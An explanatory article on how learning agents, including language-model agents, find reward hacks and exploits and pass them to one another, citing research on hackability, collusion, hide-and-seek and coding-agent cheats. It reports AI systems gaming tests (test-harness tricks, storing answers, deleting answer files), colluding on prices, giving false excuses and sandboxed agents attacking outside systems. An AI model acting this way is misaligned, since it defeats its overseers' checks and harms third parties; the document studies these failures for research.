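# How learning agents find and share exploits in shared environments

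## Learning agents, rewards and shared environments

A learning agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, receives a score and changes its behaviour over time to raise that score. Some start as untrained neural networks and learn to play a video game by trial and error. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that use tools such as a command line. Agents that share an environment sometimes find ways to score well that its designers never intended, or ways to take advantage of one another. "Exploit" is the usual word for both the flaw that makes this possible and the strategy that uses it. Exploits can also pass from agent to agent, because one agent may later read what another has changed in a shared environment, such as a code repository.

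### Reinforcement learning

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes it as a loop. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that turns what it has seen so far into an action or into probabilities over actions. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, and the loop repeats. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that might earn a positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it.

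One attempt at the task, from start to score, is a rollout, and the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards is its trajectory. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the sum reads

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. The same policy can have good and bad luck, so what training tries to raise is the expected return, written J(π) for a policy π.

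In modern systems the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A common family of methods runs a batch of rollouts, compares their returns, and shifts the weights so that the actions in the better rollouts become more likely. To find better actions, the agent has to try some whose value it does not yet know, and this is how training finds strategies that no designer thought of. The update rule uses only the return, so it reinforces a cheat as much as a brilliant strategy that earns the same return.

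### Proxy reward and intended objective

A learning agent receives a proxy reward, which usually differs, for good reasons, from the intended objective, the task its designers want done. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. This happens so rarely that rewarding it alone would teach an agent nothing, so researchers commonly reward the game's running score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

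The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score was a good enough measure of racing, but the agent learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

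This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails the intended objective. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal, and explains that such rewards can change which policy is best. They avoid this in one special form, where the reward for each step is only the change in some measure of progress. A boat that returns to its starting point then gains nothing from the loop. The layout of the course mattered too, so nobody could have found the problem by reading the reward function alone. As Dharna and colleagues point out, a reward for following the path becomes a reward for staying put because the targets reappear, and on a track without the lagoon the agent would probably not have learned to circle.

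Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can go wrong in this way. Take two reward functions, R₁ for the true reward and R₂ for the proxy, and write J₁ and J₂ for the expected return under each. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

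J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy in a given set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no switch within the set does this, the pair is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen's value, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Small differences in true value can change whether a proxy is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable.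 If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen.

The main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, only trivial pairs of rewards are unhackable: either both rank every policy identically, or one rates all policies the same. Expected return is a sum of the rewards for each combination of situation and action, weighted by how often the policy reaches that combination. The frequencies that randomising policies can produce form a solid region, with room to move in every direction. Unless one sum is constant or both rise in exactly the same direction, some small change in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist.

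Nearly every proxy in practical use is therefore hackable, which makes the label less informative. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because some policy might neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though no training run would ever find that policy. A proxy can also be hackable without leading to any hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a looser test in *Correlated Proxies*, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on it for one of its proofs. The test starts from a reference policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and true reward rise and fall together. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the reference policy does. With human play as the reference, the circling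 boat looks like a clear failure on this test.

### Several agents at once

When more than one agent is learning, the standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six ingredients:

(N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ)

- N is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
- Aⁱ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action.
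- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action.
- Rⁱ is the reward function of agent i, which depends on the state, the joint action and the state that follows.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

Only the actions and rewards are indexed by agent. The agents share an environment in the sense that there is one state for all of them and the transition function P depends on all their actions together. The combination of their policies is the joint policy. If the agents decide independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities that each agent's policy gives to its own action. Each agent's expected return depends on the whole joint policy, so it can fall when other agents change their policies, even if the agent's own policy stays the same.

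Murphy writes out what the environment looks like from the position of agent i:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aⁱ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ) × Π πʲ(aʲ | s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and a⁻ⁱ is the other agents' actions. The sum is over every combination of actions the other agents might take, and the product is the probability of each combination. Suppose a door opens only when two agents push it together. If the second agent pushes 20 percent of the time, the first agent's push works 20 percent of the time. Once the second agent has learned to push 90 percent of the time, the same push works 90 percent of the time, even though the door has not changed. Zhang and colleagues call this non-stationarity, and it undermines most of the guarantees that hold for a single learner.

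Markov games differ in how the agents' rewards are related. In a fully cooperative game, the agents either all receive the same reward or receive individual rewards and try to raise the team's average. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one agent's gain is the other's loss. All other games are general-sum, meaning that each agent has its own reward and the agents' rewards may conflict in some situations and align in others. These arrangements can be nested, as when two teams compete and the members of each team receive the same reward.

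A team of agents can hack a shared reward just as a single agent can hack its own. In a set of StarCraft II battles used to test cooperation, the designers rewarded teams for damaging enemy units and their shields, which some units can regrow. Dharna and colleagues quote one of the designers, Mikayel Samvelyan, as saying that the agents would leave such a unit alive, let its shield recover, and damage it again. The exploit was a property of the team's joint policy, because any one agent could have ended the supply of points by killing the unit.

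Self-play trains a policy for a symmetric zero-sum game by having it play both sides. In chess, the policy takes in the board as "own pieces, opponent's pieces", so the program can move for the other side by swapping the two halves and applying the same policy. The opponent then counts as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods apply, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. Murphy notes that in zero-sum games where both players see everything, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own part. With hidden information, or with rewards that do not sum to zero, self-play may instead cycle through strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to whatever beats the last move, and the resulting policies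 can be easy to beat. Developers therefore usually train against several versions of the policy instead of only the latest.

### Language-model agents

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large corpus. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where the model is the policy, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the prompt plus everything written since. For mathematics and programming, a computer can score the model's work by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the submitted code against tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the model receives it only after it has finished.

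The widely used algorithm GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, updates a model by comparing the rewards of several rollouts on the same task. For each task, the model produces a group of rollouts, often about eight. The algorithm scores each rollout by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass scores roughly +1.7 and each failure roughly −0.6. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's score, and the update makes tokens with positive scores more likely. If one of the two passes exploits a gap in the tests, its tokens get the same +1.7 as those in the honest solution.

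A model working as an agent reads the task, issues a command, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits something or runs out of time. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks that each had an honest solution and a shortcut, such as leftover information that gave the answer away. Exploitation rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. Among two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training, DeepSeek-V3, whose later training consisted mainly of imitating good answers, exploited shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. Thaman notes that their whole later training differed, so the gap does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar evidence from small test worlds, where directly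 optimising the reward raised the visible score while hidden safety performance did not improve and sometimes fell.

All of that learning happens in the weights. It is slow and expensive, but it lasts, because every later rollout by every copy of the model starts from the new weights. Language models also learn in context. The context is the text in front of the model, including the task, the output of its tools and any messages. A useful trick that appears there can change what the model does next without changing the weights, but the lesson is lost when the context is gone unless someone has written it down. Other methods fall in between. Murphy describes one that leaves the model frozen and improves its prompt over many rounds by rewriting it in response to written feedback.

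Teams of language-model agents often consist of one model run with several prompts, so that one copy plans, for example, and another writes code. Murphy doubts that such a team should be called multi-agent, because the copies do not each maximise their own reward and amount to modules of one larger agent. The objection is fair for questions about incentives, but it matters less for the spread of exploits, because a copy that has not seen a trick can still read about it from one that has.

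### One agent's actions, another's observations

Agents rarely see the full state of a Markov game. In the partially observable version, each agent starts a step by choosing an action based on its own history. The environment then moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own observation of that state and its own reward, which it adds to its history. The environment determines what an observation contains, which may include traces of what other agents did. Any route by which such traces reach an agent is a channel, even if nobody built it for communication.

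In a game world, the traces are physical. A wall that one agent moves is an obstacle for the next, and in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, two teams responding to such changes pushed each other into exploiting flaws in the simulated physics. In a software project, the traces are text, which can carry a whole strategy. An agent that opens another agent's file may find a method it would not have thought of, along with evidence that the method passed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that agents that had picked up reward hacking in training induced it, through code and shared memory, in stronger models that had not. Even agents meant to work separately can still have channels for sharing cheats, as OpenAI found in 2026.

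## When a surprising strategy counts as an exploit

A strategy can surprise its designers, or be copied from another agent, without being a cheat. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a kind of move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. Move 37, as it is now known, helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players now use the idea. A year later the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by making enormous "overbets", sometimes around $10,000 into a pot of only one or two hundred. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. Few people had foreseen either strategy, but both programs won by the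 rules, and their designers wanted them to win.

To decide whether a strategy is an exploit, it helps more to ask whose intention it violates and who loses by it than to ask whether anyone foresaw it, which is a poor test.

| Kind of strategy | Whose intention it violates | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Unexpected but legitimate strategy:** reaches the intended objective by a route nobody foresaw | Nobody's | At most an opponent, in a way the game allows |
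| **Exploit of the environment:** gains reward from a flaw in the scoring or the simulated world | The designers' | The designers, who get a high score without the work, and any rivals who play straight |
| **Exploit of another agent:** gains from a flaw in another agent's policy | That of whoever relies on the other agent, and the designers' too unless the game allows it | The exploited agent and the people it works for |
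| **Collusion against a third party:** two or more agents coordinate to gain at someone else's expense | That of the third party and of whoever set the rules | The third party, which may be an agent, a customer or an outside company |

Dharna and colleagues divide environment exploits further, into those that use a flawed reward and those that use a badly constrained world, but they call the boundary fuzzy. In early StarCraft II experiments, teams of agents earned more and more reward by running out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over and did the fighting, so the agents seemed to be learning to fight. The designers changed the boundary so that this player no longer stepped in, and Dharna and colleagues therefore class the case as a flawed environment. If the designers had instead penalised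 the agents for leaving, it would have been classed as a flawed reward. The same behaviour can get either label depending on the repair, and in both cases it works against the designers.

When an agent takes advantage of another agent, whether that counts as an exploit depends largely on what the game permits. Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its developers made its messages match its plans, so when it planned something an ally would dislike, a filter rejected the honest messages and it sent none. In the next round it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally, a human player, often forgave it. Deceit is an accepted part of Diplomacy, so although the ally lost out, the designers got the strong play they wanted. The same false excuse from a program negotiating a real contract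 would go against what nearly everyone involved intended.

### Collusion and its victims

In a training method called PAIRED, two learning agents can end up working together against a third. One agent designs tasks, and two others, the antagonist and the protagonist, attempt them. The task designer and the antagonist are both rewarded for the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, which should produce tasks that are hard but possible. In a robotics version, the task designer controlled forces on the robot's joints as the robot moved. According to Dharna and colleagues, the task designer appeared to recognise which agent it was facing and pushed much harder against the protagonist. The gap widened and the training failed. The researchers never fully worked out how the task designer told the two agents apart.

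Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal definition that fits this case. Take two joint policies, π and π′, a group of at least two colluders, and a separate group of victims. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j, and Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i,

where U is each agent's expected return. It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria. The definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, since the harm is the same without them.

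These inequalities cannot distinguish a rigged task from a fair one. A fair task that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot also widens the gap, so it counts as collusion relative to an easy task. The two differ in that the designers wanted the fair task.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object to the definition on other grounds. It requires a known return for every agent, and they doubt that language models have coherent preferences to measure. It also counts only agents as victims. In a 2026 incident, agents that OpenAI had confined to separate sandboxes coordinated attacks on outside systems, which harmed the company Hugging Face but left no agent worse off.

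Under Rose and colleagues' own definition, an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decides which actions are harmful. A group colludes if its members have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by watching one another's actions, and this communication leads them all to act harmfully. Ideally, one would also show that removing a message would have prevented the harm, but this requires rerunning events without the message, which is often impossible. Rose and colleagues therefore require only that harmful action follow communication. As a result, two agents who exchange messages and then misbehave independently may count as colluding.

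### Hacks that belong to a joint policy

Collusion needs at least two agents, and so can an ordinary reward hack. Suppose two agents earn a point whenever a parcel crosses a scanner, while the designers want deliveries. Agent A fetches parcels on one side and agent B delivers them on the other. A parcel crosses only if one agent hands it over and the other takes it. An honest A takes no parcel back, and an honest B delivers whatever it takes. The alternative for each agent is to loop, which means waiting at the scanner, taking any parcel on offer and handing it straight back. A looping A begins by handing over one parcel. Over 100 steps the four combinations give these results:

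| Agent A | Agent B | Points | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 12 | 12 |
| Loops | Works | 1 | 1 |
| Works | Loops | 1 | 0 |
| Loops | Loops | 100 | 0 |

If only A loops, B delivers the first parcel and A waits indefinitely for B to hand it back. If only B loops, it takes one parcel, fails to hand it back and keeps holding it. The parcel crosses at every step only when both loop.

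Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies, and in this example the pair of rewards is hackable on some sets but not others. It is hackable on the set of all four joint policies, because switching from work to the double loop raises points from 12 to 100 and cuts deliveries from 12 to 0. If B always works and only A chooses, working earns A more points and also produces more deliveries, so the pair is unhackable. The same is true if A always works and only B chooses, so the hack requires both agents to loop.

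A tester who pairs each agent with an honest partner would therefore see a looping agent score only 1 point and look merely useless. Honest work and the double loop are both stable in the limited sense that an agent who switches alone lowers the team's score, from 12 to 1 if both were working and from 100 to 1 if both were looping.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the return. Similarly, in a joint hack, the agents' contributions are jointly necessary but individually insufficient.

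Whether the parcel loop counts as collusion depends on the definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word for unwanted cooperation generally, including between agents whose interests already coincide, so the loop could qualify. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires secret collaboration against the system designer's rules or objectives, at others' expense, so the loop doesn't qualify because it isn't secret. It also isn't collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, because no agent loses. "Joint exploit of the environment" is a clearer term for the loop, with "collusion" kept for cases where someone other than the designers is harmed.

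The repair that would stop the circling boat works here too, which is to reward only the change in some measure of progress. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites the formula that Andrew Ng and colleagues gave for such a reward in 1999:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ is the measure of progress, s the old state and s′ the new one. Let φ be the number of parcels past the scanner and set γ to 1. A forward crossing then earns a point and a backward crossing costs one, so 100 steps of looping earn nothing. A heap of parcels dumped just beyond the scanner would still score, however, so this term has to come on top of a reward for actual deliveries.

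### Working tests for a hack

Outside toy examples, nobody has the true returns to compare with the score. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues, who traced cheats from one coding agent to another in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, needed a rule they could apply to thousands of programs. Their agents earned reward when a standard testing tool passed their code. This evaluator is leaky because it runs in the same process as the agent's code and loads files the agent supplies, so a submission can interfere with its own grading. Three tricks for doing this were already known: ending the test run early with a signal of success, returning an object that tests as equal to anything, and changing how the tool reports its results. The researchers also built a strict evaluator, which blocks all three by running the bare solution separately and comparing its output, as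 text, with the expected answer.

A submission s, tested on cases C, is a confirmed reward hack under this rule:

RH(s, C) = 1 if and only if D(s) ≠ ∅, E_leaky(s, C) = 1 and E_strict(s, C) = 0

D(s) is the set of known mechanisms that an automatic scan finds in the code, and each evaluator E gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each condition removes a different kind of false alarm:

- **A known mechanism is present.** Without this condition, a sound program that fails the strict evaluator for some unrelated reason would count as a hack.
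- **The leaky evaluator passes it.** This excludes attempts that did not work, for instance because the suspicious code never ran.
- **The strict evaluator fails it.** This excludes programs that solve the problem and contain a trick they did not need.

Even together, the conditions do not prove that the trick caused the pass. A correct program could contain an inactive trick and fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. That seems rare. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and found that all were genuine.

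The rule's larger weakness is that it misses some hacks. If a program uses a new trick that passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one, the rule misses it because the scan does not recognise the trick. The rule also misses programs that simply store the expected answers, since both evaluators use the same test inputs and these programs pass both. Two of the four trained models passed some strict tests mainly by storing answers, so their strict pass rate overstated how often they solved the problem. The rule's counts are therefore best read as a lower bound on hacking.

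In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a study of how agents copy teammates' cheats, Vaid (2026) designs the tasks so that passing a faulty test is itself a reason to suspect an exploit. One expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so every correct solution fails. Agents are told not to change or bypass the tests or write special cases for particular inputs, and to stop and explain why if they cannot finish the task.

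An automatic detector uses the code and the test results to flag possible cheats. Readers who do not know the experimental condition then examine every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. They look for code that refers to specific test inputs, breaks the rules by adjusting a value to pass a test, or modifies the test file. In most of the experiments, a submission counts as a cheat only if the detector flagged it and one of these readers confirmed the flag. The main kind of cheat is storing answers, which Hu and colleagues' rule does not cover.

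Blinding keeps readers from finding more cheats where the hypothesis predicts them. But the readers are language models, so any misconception they share goes uncorrected. They also count a general formula that happens to fit the visible tests as honest. The last experiment uses no readers and counts every submission that passes the faulty test as a cheat, so the same formula would be honest in one part of the study and a cheat in another. The method also requires a deliberately broken test, while Hu and colleagues' rule works on ordinary tasks.

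Both tests label a single submission, so neither would be enough for the parcel case. Hu and colleagues' rule can be adapted by treating the scanner as the leaky evaluator, a count of deliveries as the strict evaluator, and a parcel that crosses twice as the known mechanism. The label would then apply to the team's trajectory rather than to either agent's part in it.

### When the designers never considered the case

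All these tests assume that somebody knows what the designers intended, but critics can reply that the designers often had no relevant intention. If the designers of a simulator never imagined that agents would leave the battlefield, they had no view on whether agents should be allowed to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that, for the agent, an exploit is just how the environment works and so "a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward". If the designers had no view on the strategy either, calling it a hack looks like a complaint made after the fact.

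Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as scoring well "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood". Under this definition, the deserted battlefield is an exploit, because the designers objected as soon as they saw it, but Move 37 is not, because experts approved of it once they understood it, even though it baffled them at first. The definition is harder to apply in other cases, such as StarCraft. Winning the game is fairly well defined, but people may tacitly assume a limit on how many commands a player issues per minute. Two designers could both understand that an agent wins by inhuman speed and still disagree about whether it cheated.

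The reply also works only if the designers can understand the strategy. Farquhar and colleagues trust Move 37 because the reward in Go is perfectly specified, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack. They warn that people may be unable to tell which it is, or may not even notice that they need to ask.

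Experimenters can avoid much of this by fixing the intention in advance. The cleaning gridworld study mentioned above specifies both the proxy and the true reward before training, so whether a strategy is a hack can be calculated from the two rewards. Vaid's faulty tests and written prohibitions do much the same for code. But these results only cover gaps that someone thought to build, so they leave the objection about unforeseen gaps unresolved.

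Other researchers avoid this argument by narrowing the definition. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines hacking separately for each environment because people can reasonably disagree about whether a strategy qualifies. In one environment, a model earns reward by flattering certain users. The narrow definition covers only sorting users by how trusting they are and answering the groups differently, while a broad one covers any agreement for reasons other than truth. The choice of definition affects the findings, since the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning revealed the hack significantly less often under the narrow one. A precise definition makes results reproducible but does not show that it covers the right strategies.

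The objection is strongest where several agents answer to different people. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that the model proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". An owner who cared only about profit might fully understand this strategy and approve of it, but the customers paying the higher prices would object. Asking what people would want if they understood the strategy therefore gives no single answer, and anyone who calls it collusion has to say whose objection counts.

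## How competition exposes flaws in the environment

A lone agent has little reason to keep searching once it has found a strategy that scores well. The boat in CoastRunners could circle its lagoon for as long as training lasted, because the targets kept reappearing and no other boat was learning to stop it. When an agent has an opponent that is also learning, a good strategy stops working once the opponent learns to counter it, and the agent has to search again.

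Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate the effect of competition with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, this stops the black territory from growing. The result is ordinary Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

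In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks chosen to direct learning. Leibo and colleagues use the word autocurriculum for a sequence that the agents generate themselves, because a change in one agent's strategy sets the others a new task. Each agent's return depends on all the agents' policies, so agent 1's best policy can change whenever agent 2 learns something. At first, agent 2 may play in a way that gives agent 1 the same return whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no signal to learn from. If agent 2 then switches strategy, some of agent 1's options may start to give higher returns than others. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", because agents reach unfamiliar situations by doing whatever gives the highest return against a changing opponent, without having to try new things for their own sake.

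Some of those situations involve flaws in the environment. Exploiting a flaw may be the only strategy that works against a strong opponent, even if it gains the agent nothing against a weak one.

However, competition can stop pushing agents to find new strategies. Self-play can cycle through the same few tasks, as in rock-paper-scissors, sometimes because the agents have forgotten how to beat old strategies. When only a few strategies are possible, Leibo and colleagues expect play to approach a Nash equilibrium, which ends the search for new ones.

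### The hide-and-seek experiment

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) ran an autocurriculum for hundreds of millions of games in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab nearby objects, and lock objects in place so that only their own team can unlock them. Each game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

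After that, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents are also penalised 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Each agent acts on its own observations, but all of them use the same network weights, so whatever one learns in training is available to the rest. Runs with separate weights went through the same stages but needed more games.

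Six strategies appeared in turn. The last count in the table comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from the paper.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared | Innovation or exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| **Running and chasing** | Few | Innovation, though a modest one: this is the game as the designers described it |
| **Fort building:** hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million | Innovation: it uses the boxes and locks as intended |
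| **Ramp use:** seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million | Innovation: climbing is what a ramp is for |
| **Ramp defence:** hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million | Innovation: the rules let a team deny its opponents a tool |
| **Box surfing:** seekers ride a box to the fort | About 380 million | Exploit: it depends on unrealistic physics |
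| **Surf defence:** hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million | Innovation: a legitimate answer to an exploit |

A seeker surfs by dragging a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the hiders' shelter. This works because the simulator lets agents apply a force to themselves even when they are not on the ground. If a seeker grips the box beneath it while applying this force, the box moves with it.

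The researchers had believed that ramp defence would be the last stage, but surfing appeared after about 270 million more games. OpenAI later wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported". Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing but found it exciting. The paper presents surfing as one of six stages of growing skill, but its closing discussion lists it among "unwanted behaviors" that come from inaccuracies in the environment. The second description seems right, since Dharna and colleagues report that the designers wanted strategies a human player might try, without help from flaws in the physics.

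The flaw had been there since the first game, but while the ramps were free, a seeker could take one to the fort and presumably had little to gain from riding a box. The hiders gave seekers a reason to ride boxes when they locked the ramps away.

Other exploits fell outside the six stages. The first versions of the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up something to hide behind and run away with it forever. Dharna and colleagues write that this let the hiders win every time, but the technology site Packt Hub, in a summary of OpenAI's findings, describes it as rare. The designers then added walls and the penalty for leaving. Hiders next found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This served the same purpose as ramp defence, but it relied on a fault in how the simulator handled contact between objects. According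 to Packt Hub, seekers could also launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

In a simpler arena with one fixed room, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside, which removed much of the incentive to push a ramp out. They left surfing in the main experiment, where the hiders partly countered it by learning to lock every box. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do this, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence.

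The team also tried a game in which seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still frozen and wall them in with boxes, rather than build a large fort around the food as the team had expected. Adjusting the penalty for going near the walls changed how quickly the hiders learned this, but they learned it in every version. The strategy relied on the hiders' long head start, not on a fault in the physics, and the researchers admired it, so it is better described as an innovation than an exploit.

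The number of stages depended on the variety of the arenas as well as on competition. With random walls, agents reached all six stages. With no walls and one agent on each side, they reached only two, and in most of these versions the hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields. Scale also mattered, because runs with too little experience per update never reached ramp defence.

For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. A lone agent moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted as new. When rotation and speed also counted, it moved them much less, because it could reach new situations without doing anything interesting. Opponents give agents a reason to concentrate on changes that affect who wins. But Baker and colleagues measured movement rather than the number of flaws found, so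 the comparison only indirectly supports the claim that competition exposes flaws.

### Earlier competitors in digital evolution

Competing programs had produced such surprises for decades in digital evolution. In this field, a computer repeatedly copies programs with random changes, and some variants outlast others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected researchers' first-hand accounts of these surprises, which had mostly spread by word of mouth.

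In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs competed at noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board, with five in a row to win. Most students submitted conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network whose way of encoding moves allowed enormous coordinates. It won many games by immediately requesting a square extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. Because the tournament counted a crash as a loss, the network could win by exploiting how its opponents stored the board, without playing the game better than they did.

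In Tom Ray's Tierra, from 1990, programs copied themselves, with errors, inside a virtual computer that removed the oldest and the most faulty. Parasites soon appeared that lacked copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Some programs became immune, some parasites got round the immunity, and "hyper-parasites" took over parasites' processing time to copy themselves. This is almost a pure autocurriculum. The parasites exploited other programs, but they did not hack a reward, because Tierra had no score and Ray had set no objective beyond hoping for an interesting ecology.

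In another experiment, small robots with blue lights evolved to find food and avoid poison. After some evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison. Others lit up at the food but drove behind it, where their rivals could not see the light. The experimenters had expected competitors to leave their lights off. They were studying how communication evolves, so the deception was a finding and they had no need to fix it.

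An agent's exploit can also benefit its rivals. A system for repairing software scored evolved programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files. With the files missing, the test gave full marks to that program and all its peers, so the scores didn't show which one had deleted the files.

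### Newer cases with models as judges

The StarCraft II teams that farmed enemy shields or left the battlefield date from about the same time as hide-and-seek, and the collusion in PAIRED from a year later. By 2024, part of the environment in some systems was a language model that judged other models' work. Dharna and colleagues describe one such system, ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle needed, with the aim of filling an archive with as many combinations of skills as possible. When the archive started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills its code did not require. The second model included those skills in its labels, and the archive filled up with puzzles that only looked varied. The designers fixed this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments.

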